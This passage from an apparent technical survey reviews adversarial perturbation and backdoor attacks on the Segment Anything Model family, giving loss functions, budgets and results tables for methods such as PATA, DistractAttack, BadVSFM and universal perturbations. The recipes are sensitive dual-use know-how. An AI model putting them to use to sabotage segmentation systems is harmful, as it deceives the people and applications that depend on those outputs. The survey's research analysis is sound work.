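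Some of these masks are more believable than others. A circle on a dog looks like an error. A cow's outline has the shape of a real object, but its edges don't follow anything in the picture. The mask of the person's legs is the most believable, because its outline follows the edges of something in the picture and it is often unclear which object a click refers to. The evidence is all selected pictures, with no scores for how closely the masks match their targets or how often the attack fails.

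### Borrowing the features of another image

Zheng and colleagues also tried to make SAM return a mask from another image, but without knowing where the user would click. They scored the attack by the mIoU between the mask after the attack and the mask that SAM returns for the same click on the other image, so here a higher value means a stronger attack. They used 100 images from SAM's training data and Attack-SAM's usual budget and step size.

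The first attempt added up Attack-SAM's loss over many random clicks. With 100 clicks, the mIoU was 58% for those clicks and 47% for 64 new ones. More clicks made the perturbation more general but reduced its success on the clicks used to compute it, because a change that helps with one click can hurt with another.

Their own method, the prompt-agnostic target attack (PATA), leaves out the mask decoder. With $E$ for the image encoder and $x_t$ for the other image, the attacker minimises

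$$\|E(x + \delta) - E(x_t)\|^2$$

The decoder gets information about the picture only through these features, so if they match those of the other image, it will return that image's mask wherever the user clicks. PATA reached an mIoU of 76% with SAM's smallest encoder, ViT-B, and two other measures of feature distance did about as well.

The same perturbations worked much less well on the larger encoders, with 26% on ViT-L and 23% on ViT-H. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the borrowed features were too weak. To test this, they added the attacked image to an unrelated one, computed the features of the sum, and asked which of the two images it resembled more:

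$$fd = \cos(f_{\text{adv}}, f_{\text{mix}}) - \cos(f_{\text{com}}, f_{\text{mix}})$$

Here $f_{\text{adv}}$, $f_{\text{com}}$ and $f_{\text{mix}}$ are the features of the attacked image, the competing image and their sum. A positive value means the attacked image dominates. As PATA ran for more steps, the features became more like the target's, but the value fell, so the competing image could dominate them more easily.

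PATA+ adds a term to the loss that rewards dominance. PATA++ reduces the computation by using a single competitor at each step. This competitor is a random patch cropped from the original image, so the attacker needs no other images. PATA++ raised the mIoU to 31% on ViT-L and 27% on ViT-H. Adding gradient smoothing brought these to 34% and 30%. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 without smoothing gave 42% and 35%.

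The lower figures should be read with some caution, because two unrelated masks around the same click often overlap a little by chance. When Zheng and colleagues gave the dominance term ten times its normal weight, the mIoU fell to about 14%. If the attack had mostly stopped working at that weight, a fair part of the 27% on ViT-H is chance overlap.

PATA also shows that a result can be plausible in some ways and not in others. Its masks have the outlines of real objects, and the change to the image stays within the usual perturbation budget. But the attack replaces the features of the whole image, so it changes every other object's mask too. Anyone who laid the masks over the photograph would see outlines from a different photograph.

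### Cutting up large segments and inflating small ones

Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024), in *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model (SAM)*, also pull an image's features towards those of another picture, but they make that picture themselves by running SAM on the original image and turning the resulting segments into a guide map of random colours. A segment counts as large if its area exceeds that of a square cell whose sides are one tenth of the image's shorter side (22,500 pixels in an image of 1,500 by 2,000 pixels). The method cuts each large segment along a grid and gives every piece its own colour. It expands each small segment outwards in 100 steps, then gives it a single colour.

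The guide map goes through SAM's encoder like any other picture. With $y_a$, $y_s$ and $y_g$ for the features of the attacked image, the original and the guide map, the loss is

$$L = \text{sim}(y_a, y_s) - \lambda\,\text{sim}(y_a, y_g)$$

where sim is the inner product scaled by the lengths of the vectors and $\lambda$ is 1. To move away from the original and towards the guide map, the attacker has to minimise this loss. The paper's text and pseudocode maximise it, which would do the opposite. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, since the reported attack is strong.

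Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images with 98,875 masks, at 8/255 and with 40 steps. They measured overlap with the correct masks, so a lower score again means a stronger attack. The mIoU fell to 27% on ViT-B, the encoder used to compute the perturbations. The best of the seven older attacks they tried was UAD, which simulates a deformation of the image and left an mIoU of 52%.

Liu and colleagues switched parts of the method on and off to test how much of this is due to the guide map. Besides the map, the method has three additions that other attacks also use: momentum, which carries over part of the previous gradient; random shifts, rotations and changes of scale; and gradients averaged over several image sizes.

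| Version | mIoU, ViT-B | mIoU, ViT-L | Masks with IoU of 10% or less, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 71% | 24% |
| Guide map only | 46% | 71% | 33% |
| Three additions only | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| Guide map and additions | 27% | 28% | 56% |

The additions account for most of the drop in mIoU, and for nearly all of it on ViT-L. The map mainly increases the share of masks that the attack almost completely destroys. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to segments splitting and merging, but they show this only in pictures. They could have tested it by counting the segments before and after the attack and comparing their sizes. Their scores measure destruction rather than plausibility, and an object cut into squares would hardly look plausible.

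Liu and colleagues' comparison also casts some doubt on PATA. In their tests on ViT-B, masks after PATA still overlapped the correct ones by 61%. Zheng and colleagues reported a 76% overlap with the masks of a different image. These results are hard to reconcile unless the correct masks were already similar to those of the other image. However, the teams used different images and may have prompted SAM differently.

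### Moving the mask to a rival object

An attacker's most believable false target may be an object that the model is already prone to confuse with the real one. Gebremedhin and colleagues based DistractAttack, their attack on SAM 2, on this idea. If SAM 2 is tracking one runner in a race, a mask that moves to the next runner looks like an ordinary tracking error.

The attack runs SAM 2 on the clean and the altered video in parallel and collects rival regions from three sources. Some are parts of the clean frame whose features resemble the target more than they resemble its background. Others come from the alternative masks the decoder computes but doesn't select. The rest are regions outside the target that draw the decoder's attention once the perturbation takes effect. The attack keeps a record of the rivals that come up repeatedly.

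Two of its loss terms work directly on the mask. The first lowers the model's confidence inside the target's clean mask:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \text{BCE}_{M^{s}}(M^{a}, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the desired values. $M^{a}$ is the mask under attack, $M^{s}$ is the clean mask, and the subscript means that only pixels inside the clean mask count. ClipMSE, by contrast, also pushes down the rest of the image, which would suppress the rivals too. The second term raises confidence inside the rival regions $P^j$:

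$$L_{\text{disp}} = \sum_j w^j\, \text{BCE}_{P^j}(M^{a}, 1)$$

The weights $w^j$ are larger for rivals that resemble those in the record. Equal weights weakened the attack because SAM 2 tracks a single object and the rivals pulled the mask in several directions. A third term makes the target's features more like the rivals'.

Gebremedhin and colleagues score two kinds of failure separately. Drift-rate error covers frames in which the tracker follows something other than the target, and not-reported error covers frames in which it wrongly treats the target as absent. With one perturbation for the whole video, DistractAttack's drift error was 4.4 times that of the nearest competing attack, and its not-reported error was 7.3 times as high. So the attack often makes the target disappear as well as moving the mask, although it is meant to do more than erase the target. The mask also doesn't have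 to land on another complete object to count as drift, since a mask over a patch of road is off target too.

### Would SAM's quality score give a false mask away?

An application could reject masks that SAM gives a low quality score. The experiments with Attack-SAM, PATA and the region-guided attack don't report this score for their false masks, so they don't directly test whether this check would reject them.

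Some indirect evidence suggests that the score would not help against PATA++. Zheng and colleagues show examples from SAM's automatic mode in which the attacked image produces a full set of masks resembling those of the other image. If they left on that mode's usual filters for quality and stability, the false masks passed both. They would probably pass because the decoder receives features much like those of an ordinary photograph, so it is unlikely to give the resulting masks low scores.

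SAM might give a lower quality score to a circular mask forced onto a dog, because Attack-SAM changes the mask's logits without accounting for that score. But SAM computes the score from the same attacked features, and an attacker with access to the gradients could keep the score high by adding a term to the loss. A defender should therefore not rely on the score against an attacker who knows about the check.

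Disagreement between the candidate masks may be another warning sign. On ten clean videos, Gebremedhin and colleagues found that SAM 2's candidates differed more when the model was less confident that the object was present. They used this disagreement to find rivals for their attack, and a defender could watch for it too. It is unclear whether the signal would survive an attack designed to suppress it.

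Of these experiments on false masks, those by Zheng and colleagues come closest to measuring plausibility, because they score the false mask's overlap with a real object's mask. But a high overlap shows only that the attacker controls the output. To test plausibility directly, researchers could ask people whether the masks look right for the picture, or check whether the outlines follow visible edges.

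### A model that behaves until it sees a trigger

All the attacks above alter only the image. A backdoor attack instead tampers with the model during training so that it works normally on ordinary images but fails when a trigger appears. Whoever later uses the trigger doesn't have to compute anything. The attacker has to deliberately preserve the model's normal behaviour so that it passes ordinary tests.

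BadSeg alters masks while keeping them plausible by poisoning part of the training data. The training loss is the sum of the ordinary loss on clean images and the same loss on images that contain a trigger pattern and are paired with false masks. To design the trigger, Zhang, Tian and colleagues train a stand-in model and search for the best shape, size, position, number and strength of the pattern. Each of these is chosen from a fixed list, so the choice has no gradient. The search therefore uses a smooth approximation and selects one option from each list at the end.

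They adapted the attack to promptable models in three forms, and tested it on photographs of chemistry experiments with the smallest version of SAM 2:

| Effect of the trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Distorts the mask | 0.913 |
| Erases the mask | 0.908 |
| Adds a mask where there is no object | 0.917 |

For conventional networks, the paper defines success as the share of targeted pixels that change as planned. If the same definition applies here, the success rate of 0.908 means that about 91% of the targeted pixels were removed from the masks, not that 91% of the masks were empty.

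The paper says that the attack preserves SAM's normal performance, but it gives no clean-image scores for SAM 2. Its evidence comes from conventional networks such as ConvNeXt-T, whose mIoU on clean street scenes was 0.632 without a backdoor and 0.631 with one that makes it label cars as road. On triggered images, the mIoU outside the attacked pixels was 0.628. This last figure directly measures how well the rest of the scene is preserved, which studies of attacks on SAM rarely report.

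Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, found that older backdoor methods hardly worked on SAM 2. The prompt points so firmly to the real object that the model learns to ignore the trigger. Their own method, BadVSFM, trains the model in two stages and assumes that the attacker controls the training and then publishes the finished model. The first stage changes only the image encoder $f$ and uses the encoder $f'$ of a clean model as a reference:

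$$L_1 = \lambda_1 \underset{\text{triggered}}{\text{mean}} \|f(x) - f'(x_{\text{target}})\|^2 + \underset{\text{clean}}{\text{mean}} \|f(x) - f'(x)\|^2$$

The first term gives all triggered frames the features of one chosen image, and the second keeps the features of clean frames unchanged. The second stage trains the mask decoder to return an empty mask for triggered frames, whatever the prompt, and penalises the squared difference between its logits and the reference model's on clean frames. This penalty is the same kind of preservation term as in the shirt-and-hat example, except that the attacker adjusts the model's weights instead of the pixels.

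The table shows results on DAVIS, a standard set of test videos, with a patch of random texture blended into the corner of each triggered frame. The J&F score combines overlap with outline accuracy.

| Model | Clean mIoU, click | Clean J&F, click | Clean J&F, box | Triggered frames emptied, click | Triggered frames emptied, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.642 | 0.526 | 0.729 | 2.1% | 0% |
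| Older method | 0.589 | 0.404 | 0.574 | 3.4% | 0% |
| BadVSFM | 0.596 | 0.411 | 0.583 | 95.3% | 94.1% |

The success rates are impressive because a frame counts as a success only if its mask is completely empty. The rate drops to 66% when the user supplies a full mask of the object in the first frame, presumably because that prompt is less ambiguous.

The claim that BadVSFM largely preserves clean quality is weaker. It holds in comparison with the older backdoor, but J&F is about a fifth lower than for the model without a backdoor, with both clicks and boxes. Someone who compared those two models on ordinary videos would probably notice. On a second dataset, LVOS, J&F for clicks fell less, from 0.474 to 0.433. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that varying the weights in both losses between 0.5 and 2 made little difference, but they didn't test the losses without the preservation terms.

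BadVSFM can also produce a false mask instead of an empty one, though less reliably. In one test, the attack trained SAM 2 to return a circle in the middle of the frame when a simpler trigger, a solid patch, appeared in the corner. The average overlap with the circle was 42% for clicks and 38% for boxes. With the same trigger and an empty mask as the goal, the attack emptied about 93% of frames. These measures aren't directly comparable, but 42% is a poor match for a simple shape. Segmentation quality on clean inputs also suffered more, with an mIoU for clicks of 0.506, compared with 0.556 for the empty-mask attack.

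The trigger can be an ordinary object. Zhang, Sun and colleagues digitally inserted a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball into the corner of the frames, and each emptied the mask in more than 91% of cases. In simulations of real filming conditions, the backdoor still worked under common changes in appearance but was less effective when much of the trigger was covered or it was far from the camera.

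## How can an attack work when the prompt is unknown?

Someone who alters an image before posting it rarely knows where another person will click. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues attacked images for one click and then clicked somewhere else. SAM still returned masks, though they were smaller than those for the clean images. Their mIoU with the clean masks was 0.42, compared with 0.05 for the attacked click.

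Their explanation is that SAM draws its mask around the click, so the perturbation mostly removes the mask there and has less effect elsewhere. The ClipMSE loss is consistent with this. After a click on a man's shirt, the pixels of his hat already have logits of around −10, where ClipMSE has no gradient. The attack is therefore not optimized to remove the hat's mask, and any damage to it is a side effect.

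The perturbation covers the whole image, but its effect is local. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes a pixel in the far corner as much as one on the shirt. But it changes both in whichever direction helps remove the shirt's mask, which may have little effect on the hat's mask.

The attack loses much less of its effect when the user clicks near the attacked point. When Shen and colleagues tested such clicks, almost none of the mask remained at the same budget. A nearby click often lands on the same object, so the requested mask is much the same.

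### Attacking many clicks at once

The obvious remedy is to attack many clicks together. With $p_k$ for the $k$-th of $K$ clicks, the attacker minimises the sum of their losses:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{ClipMSE}}(x+\delta, p_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues then tested the picture with a click outside this set:

| Clicks used in the attack | mIoU at a new click |
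|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.10 |

The first hundred clicks account for nearly all of the drop in mIoU. Another 300 lower it by only 0.03, leaving it about twice as high as when the click is known. One reason may be that many of the extra clicks land on objects the attack already covers. Another is that clicks compete for the same small budget, as Zheng and colleagues found when they tried to impose the masks of another image. The conflict is probably milder for mask removal, because the attack then has to lower the logits for every click.

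Each extra click adds fairly little computation because only the small mask decoder has to run again. Using a hundred clicks at most roughly doubles the computation per step.

An attacker can also choose the prompts more carefully. *Vanish into Thin Air*, which attacks SAM 2, divides each frame into equal regions and draws one random prompt in each, so the prompts cover the whole frame. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, which attacks SAM 3, searches for the prompts for which the model is hardest to fool and concentrates on those.

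### Attacking every click in a region

An attacker who wants to hide one object doesn't need to cover the whole picture. Shen and colleagues (2024) draw a rectangle $R$ around the object and try to make SAM fail for any click inside it. Ideally, the attacker would minimise the average loss over every pixel in the rectangle, but that would mean running the decoder for hundreds of thousands of clicks at each step. Their sampling-based region attack (S-RA) replaces them with an evenly spaced grid $P$ of $m \times n$ points:

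$$L_{\text{S-RA}} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{p \in P} L_{\text{ClipMSE}}(x+\delta, p)$$

This attack is many-click Attack-SAM with the clicks spaced evenly within a rectangle, so that random gaps can't leave part of the object uncovered. Shen and colleagues tested both this attack and Attack-SAM aimed at the rectangle's centre with a random click inside the rectangle. Each rectangle was a third of the image's width and a third of its height.

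| Budget | mIoU, centre only | mIoU, grid (S-RA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.206 | 0.030 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 8/255 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 16/255 | 0.037 | 0.013 |

The grid matters most when the perturbation budget is small. At 2/255, the grid attack leaves about a seventh as much overlap as the single-click attack. At 8/255, the usual budget, both attacks remove nearly all the overlap, so an attacker with full access to the model hardly needs the grid for a rectangle of this size.

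Their second version, the transferable region attack (T-RA), is meant for target models whose gradients the attacker can't compute. At each step it makes several altered copies of the picture. To make each copy, it adds a little random noise, converts the picture into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, multiplies each frequency by a random factor, and converts the result back. With $\rho = 0.1$, the factors lie between 0.9 and 1.1. T-RA then computes a PGD step for each copy and averages the steps. Shen and colleagues argue that different models rely on different frequencies, so a perturbation that works on all the copies should be less specific to one model.

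In a test of how dense the grid has to be, T-RA lost rather little effectiveness with fewer than half the points. At 8/255, the mIoU rose from 0.090 with points 50 pixels apart to 0.127 with points 80 pixels apart. A rectangle of 500 by 700 pixels would hold 140 points at the closer spacing and about 50 at the wider one.

The paper's opening example shows a corgi that SAM can no longer outline, and its caption describes the area outside the rectangle as unaffected. This is weak evidence that the attack leaves other objects' masks intact. The loss includes no clicks outside the rectangle and no term that preserves their masks, and the perturbation covers the whole picture. Attack-SAM uses the same loss, and its perturbations shrank masks elsewhere. Some objects also extend beyond the rectangle. If part of a lawn lies inside it, the attack targets the whole lawn's mask for clicks there, and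 a click on the grass outside may well fail too. Shen and colleagues could have settled this by measuring the mIoU for clicks outside the rectangle.

### Distorting the image features

Croce and Hein (2023) leave the prompt out altogether. With $\phi$ for the image encoder, their attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

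This attack pushes the image's features as far as possible from their clean values. If the features move far enough, the decoder should draw bad masks whatever prompt the user gives. Unlike PATA, the attack doesn't pull the features towards a particular target, so it needs no second image.

On the unaltered picture, the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero. The attacker therefore has to begin from a small random perturbation. Croce and Hein then ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it goes.

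Their main test used SAM's largest encoder, ViT-H, and 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with hand-drawn outlines. For each class of object in a picture, they took the largest connected piece, discarded it if it covered fewer than 900 pixels, and clicked on the point farthest from its edge. This gave 589 pairs of masks and clicks. They scored the candidate mask that SAM rated highest against the hand-drawn outline:

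| Budget | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.9% |
| 1/255 | 16.7% |
| 2/255 | 11.6% |
| 4/255 | 9.4% |
| 8/255 | 7.3% |

The smallest change an ordinary image file can store reduces the mask overlap by almost three quarters. One perturbation also covers every click on an image, so all 589 image-click pairs took 100 runs instead of the 589 needed to attack each known click separately.

Zhang and colleagues used fewer steps and a different reference for the masks, so the table doesn't show that attacking the encoder is better than attacking many clicks. Zheng and colleagues did compare the two approaches directly, and PATA, which attacks the encoder, clearly beat an attack on 100 clicks at the harder task of imposing another image's masks. They argue that both approaches have the same goal, because changing the masks for all possible clicks amounts to changing the features, which the encoder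 attack does directly.

### Other prompts on the same attacked picture

The attack doesn't use a prompt, so Croce and Hein could try many kinds of prompt on each altered image. They show the results only as selected examples, without scores.

In one, they gave SAM up to four clicks on the object and four more on places that the mask should leave out. The extra clicks generally didn't bring back the correct mask, especially at 8/255. Later measurements on SAM 3 suggest that clicking more does help somewhat. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) applies one fixed perturbation with a budget of 10/255 to three video datasets:

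| Clicks | Clean mIoU | mIoU after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 83.1% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 19.7% |

The second click doubles the overlap and the next few add little, so a user who keeps clicking recovers perhaps a quarter of the normal performance. The model and attack differ from Croce and Hein's, but the result gives a rough estimate of an effect that their pictures don't quantify.

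Boxes also gave poor masks, particularly for small and medium-sized objects. The exception was a box around the entire picture. On a clean picture, SAM outlines the background when given this box, and the attack could not completely erase that mask.

Croce and Hein also attacked SEEM, another promptable model from 2023, which accepts an object's name as a prompt. They computed new perturbations on SEEM's image encoder. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the masks for all the names they tried became clearly worse, whatever the size of the object. SEEM can also label every pixel in a picture without a prompt, and the same budget changed many of those labels, though some of the original shapes remained recognisable until the budget was increased.

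SAM's automatic mode was harder to attack. With its standard settings, a budget of 1/255 was again enough to spoil most of the masks, apart from some of the largest areas. But a slower setting, which cuts the picture into overlapping crops, segments each one and combines the results, recovered several objects in some of the attacked pictures, mostly small ones. Croce and Hein suspect that the perturbation's pixels distort the features jointly, so a crop that contains only some of them is affected less. The software also enlarges each crop to the encoder's input size, which stretches the perturbation and may weaken it further.

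Multi-crop PGD computes the attack on crops as well as on the whole picture. At each step, with a probability of 80%, it picks a random rectangle whose width and height are each between 30% and 90% of the picture's, and changes only the pixels inside it to distort the crop's features. This version spoiled the masks from the multi-crop setting more thoroughly than the original attack, leaving many tiny masks that matched no object. It was slightly less effective against the standard setting, plausibly because an average pixel now receives an update in only about 49 of the 100 steps.

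### Attacking the features that clicks and boxes share

The distance between an image's original and altered features is a crude measure of damage to its masks. Suppose an image had only two features and the decoder used only the first. A change of 10 in the second would add 100 to the squared distance without affecting any mask, while a change of 5 in the first might remove the mask but would add only 25. Croce and Hein's attack would favor the useless change because it adds more distance. The real decoder uses many features, so the inefficiency is unlikely to be this extreme, but an attacker limited to small changes has reason to concentrate on the features that affect the masks.

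Long and colleagues (2025) look for those features before they attack. Each cell of SAM's feature grid holds 256 numbers, one for each channel. The method sets one channel to zero, runs the decoder with a click and with a box, and records how much each mask changes. After repeating this for every channel, it keeps those that rank among the five most important for both the click and the box. Two random lists of five would share a channel only about one time in ten, so the method depends on clicks and boxes relying on the same channels.

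With $f_i$ for channel $i$ and $C$ for the set of shared channels, the attack then works on the loss

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \text{MSE}\big(-f_i(x),\, f_i(x+\delta)\big), \quad i \in C$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Minimising it pushes each shared channel towards the negative of its clean values, so that strong positive features become strong negative ones. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign of the update, because the published formula adds the gradient step and would therefore increase this loss. T-RA's pseudocode has the same problem.

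Long and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the masks for both the click and the box fall below an IoU of 0.5 with their clean versions. They gave all attacks 20 steps. On images from SAM's training data, the success rates were as follows:

| Attack | SAM, 8/255 | SAM, 16/255 | SAM 2, 8/255 | SAM 2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for a click | 2.5% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Computed for a box | 33.4% | 44.5% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
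| Shared channels | 36.2% | 75.6% | 19.1% | 36.9% |

Attacking the shared channels works best in every test, but on SAM it beats the box attack by a wide margin only at 16/255, twice the usual budget. At 8/255 its lead is three percentage points here and on COCO, a standard photo dataset, though it is 11 points on VOC, another photo dataset. All three attacks are less effective on SAM 2 than on SAM.

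The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, an attack on the whole encoder output like Croce and Hein's, so it doesn't show that targeting a few channels is better than distorting all 256. The method also needs a click and a box to choose its channels. If Long and colleagues used the same two prompts for the final test, as their description suggests, the experiment shows that one perturbation can defeat both types of prompt but gives little evidence about clicks in new places.

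Neither this attack nor S-RA has worked especially well on SAM 3. Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both as universal perturbations and used phrases as prompts. They scored the masks by average precision, which measures how well a model finds the right objects as well as how well it outlines them. Average precision fell from 59.4% to 47.5% with the shared-channel attack, but only to 58.5% with S-RA. Neither method was designed for these conditions, but targeting shared channels seems to transfer better than using a grid of clicks.

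### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What the attacker needs to know | Computation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many clicks | That the user will click | One encoder pass per step, plus one decoder pass per click | Other kinds of prompt are not part of the attack |
| Region | That the user will click, and on which object | As above; T-RA repeats it for every altered copy | Effect on other objects is unmeasured |
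| Whole encoder output | Nothing about the prompt | One encoder pass per step | No control over which objects lose their masks |
| Shared channels | An example click and box | One encoder pass per step, after about 500 decoder passes to choose channels | Most successes need 16/255 |

Computing time is a minor consideration for an attacker with full access to the model, since even the 500 decoder passes take no more computation than about five encoder passes. The attacker mainly gives up control over which masks are removed. Attacking the whole encoder output is the simplest choice for someone who wants to stop strangers from cutting anything out of a photograph and hardly needs that control. It is a poor choice for hiding one pedestrian while leaving the rest of the street intact. The region attack comes closer to that goal, but would probably need an extra loss term to protect the other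 masks.

### Why boxes hold out longer

In Long and colleagues' test, the click attack had a success rate of about 3%, mostly because box prompts still worked. Boxes are also the hardest prompts for the SAM 3 attack in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, even though one part of its loss gives them five times the weight of clicks. On single frames, the attack left an mIoU of 4% to 8% for boxes and less than 1% for clicks. On video, it left 25% to 41% for boxes and 6% to 8% for clicks.

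A box contains more information than a click because it marks where the object begins and ends, while a click marks one point that could belong to a shirt, a man or a crowd. On clean images from SAM's training data, Long and colleagues measured an mIoU of 94% for boxes and 32% for clicks against the correct masks. The perturbation changes only the image, so the decoder can still use the box to place a mask in roughly the right area when the image features are poor.

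The way the masks fail also makes boxes look more robust. In *SAM Meets UAP* (2023), a universal perturbation aimed at SAM's encoder made masks shrink towards the click but grow when the prompt was a box. The paper tentatively suggests that the attack brings the scores of object and background closer together. With a click, most of the picture is background, so the model labels more of the object as background too. A box limits the mask to a small area, and the mask spreads out inside it.

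A mask that fills its whole box can still have a high IoU. An oval object covers about 79% of its box, so if SAM returned the entire box, the IoU would be 0.79. Long and colleagues would count that as a failed attack, even though the mask no longer follows the object's outline at all. For a thin diagonal object that covers only 20% of its box, the same output would give an IoU of 0.2 and count as a successful attack. Some of the apparent resistance of box prompts may therefore come from the shapes of the objects.

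None of this protects a box that the attacker has foreseen, as the near-empty masks in Qiao and colleagues' experiments showed.

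## Can one perturbation remove masks from every image?

An attack that works wherever the user clicks must still be recomputed for each new image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and can add to any image. Computing the pattern requires a GPU and access to the model. Applying it is only an addition, so a phone app could add it to every photo before uploading, and an attacker could add it to live video without having seen the frames.

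### Training one pattern on many pictures

Croce and Hein kept their feature attack and summed its loss over $n$ training pictures:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi(x_i + g(\delta)) - \phi(x_i)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

As before, $\phi$ is the image encoder. The function $g$ resizes the pattern to fit each picture.

They used 100 training pictures. At each step they drew ten at random, added the current pattern to each and computed the gradients. They divided each gradient by its length, summed the results and took an ordinary PGD step. Drawing a new batch each time keeps the pattern from fitting a few pictures too closely. The main version ran for 500 steps, or 5,000 gradient computations.

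Dividing each gradient by its length stops a few images from dominating the sum. Suppose the pattern had only two colour values, and two images gave the gradients (6, 8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The plain sum is (5.2, 8.6), so both values would go up, as they would with the first image alone. The gradients have lengths 10 and 1, so after division the sum is (−0.2, 1.4), and the first value goes down.

The pattern has to be resized because images come in different shapes. Croce and Hein stored it at 1024×1024 pixels and stretched it to fit each image by copying the nearest value, which keeps every change within the budget. They did this during training too, so the pattern had to work after stretching.

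### Why a universal pattern needs a larger budget

For a quantitative test, Croce and Hein trained new patterns on 100 pictures from ADE20K and tried them on 100 others from the same dataset, with the same clicks and hand-drawn outlines as in their image-specific test:

| Budget | mIoU, one perturbation per picture | mIoU, universal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 1/255 | 16.7% | 59.0% |
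| 2/255 | 11.6% | 45.1% |
| 4/255 | 9.4% | 20.1% |
| 8/255 | 7.3% | 11.2% |

At 1/255 the universal pattern does almost nothing, but at 8/255 it is only four points behind the image-specific perturbations.

The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues gives a rough idea of why a universal pattern needs a larger budget. An attacker with one picture can move every colour value in its most harmful direction, but a fixed pattern moves each value in the same direction in all pictures. If that direction is right in 60% of pictures, the pattern does harm at 60% of the values and undoes some of it at the other 40%, which leaves a fifth of the effect. The attacker would then need five times the budget. In the table, the universal pattern needs 8/255 to do about as much damage as an image-specific perturbation at 2/255, a factor of four.

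Some of that gap may come from the short training. To save time, Croce and Hein ran only 100 steps for this test. This took about 1,000 gradient computations and produced one pattern that worked on all 100 test pictures, whereas attacking the pictures one by one took 10,000 computations. Croce and Hein expect that more steps or more training pictures would improve the universal pattern.

In SAM's automatic mode, a universal pattern at 8/255 left most pictures with almost no masks and produced many tiny masks that matched no object in some others. Training the pattern on a second random set of pictures gave similar results.

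### Training the pattern as a picture of its own

*SAM Meets UAP* (2023) first extended Attack-SAM by switching to a different training picture at every step. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, SAM's masks on unseen pictures still had an mIoU of 59.5% with its clean masks, compared with 87% under random noise of the same strength. When every step used the same picture, the mIoU on that picture fell to zero.

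The paper attributes the failure to the changing target, since each new picture pulls the pattern in a different direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because Croce and Hein also changed pictures at every step and compared each with its own clean version, and their patterns worked. But they averaged over ten pictures and attacked the features instead of the masks, and either difference could have helped.

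The method that *SAM Meets UAP* proposes instead is contrastive learning, a technique for training networks to recognise two versions of the same thing. It treats the pattern as a picture in its own right. The encoder processes the pattern alone, giving features $q$, and then the pattern added to a random photograph, giving features $k_+$. The features of $K$ other photographs, $k_-^i$, serve as counterexamples. The attacker minimises

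$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{q \cdot k_+ / T}}{e^{q \cdot k_+ / T} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{q \cdot k_-^i / T}}$$

All features have length one, so each product is a similarity of at most 1. The temperature $T$, normally 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Minimising the loss produces a pattern whose features stay recognisable over any photograph and differ from those of ordinary photographs.

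With 100 counterexamples and all similarities equal, the fraction is 1/101 and the loss is 4.6. After training, the pattern's average similarity was 0.87 to a photograph with the pattern added and 0.34 to other photographs. Putting these averages into the formula gives a loss of about 0.4.

Adding a photograph turned out to be essential. The paper also tried the alterations that contrastive learning normally uses, again on 100 unseen pictures from SA-1B, SAM's training data:

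| How the method alters the pattern | mIoU with clean masks |
|---|---|
| Crops and enlarges it | 85% |
| Adds random noise | 81% |
| Cuts a square out of it | 75% |
| Shifts its colours | 62% |
| Adds a photograph | 15% |

Cropping is hardly better than using random noise as the perturbation. The most plausible reason is that attackers will add the pattern to photographs, not crop it, and only the last row trains it for that use. The number of counterexamples also matters. The mIoU was 39% with one and 20% with ten.

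The encoder's features for two unrelated photographs had an average similarity of 0.55, but those for a photograph with and without the pattern had only 0.40. So to the encoder, an attacked photograph resembles its original less than an unrelated photograph does. This suggests that the pattern works through strong features of its own, which largely dominate the photograph's, rather than by exploiting weak spots in each photograph. PATA+ rewards a similar dominance.

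### DarkSAM: pushing foreground and background the wrong way

*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) returns to attacking the masks. It assumes an attacker who has SAM's weights but not the users' images or prompts, and who trains the perturbation on other images.

For each training picture, DarkSAM gives SAM ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into one outline of the main objects. This outline stands in for the masks that unknown prompts would produce. It divides the picture into foreground, where the logits are positive, and background. With $y$ for the logits after the attack and $m$ for a map that is 1 in the foreground and 0 elsewhere, the spatial part of the loss is

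$$J_{\text{spatial}} = \text{MSE}\big(y\,m,\, -\tau m\big) + \text{MSE}\big(y\,(1-m),\, \tau (1-m)\big)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 1. A shirt pixel with a logit of 6 has a target of −1 and contributes a squared error of 49. A wall pixel at −10 has a target of +1 and contributes 121. ClipMSE leaves such a wall pixel alone, but Zhou and colleagues argue that turning the background into a false object makes it harder for SAM to segment the real object.

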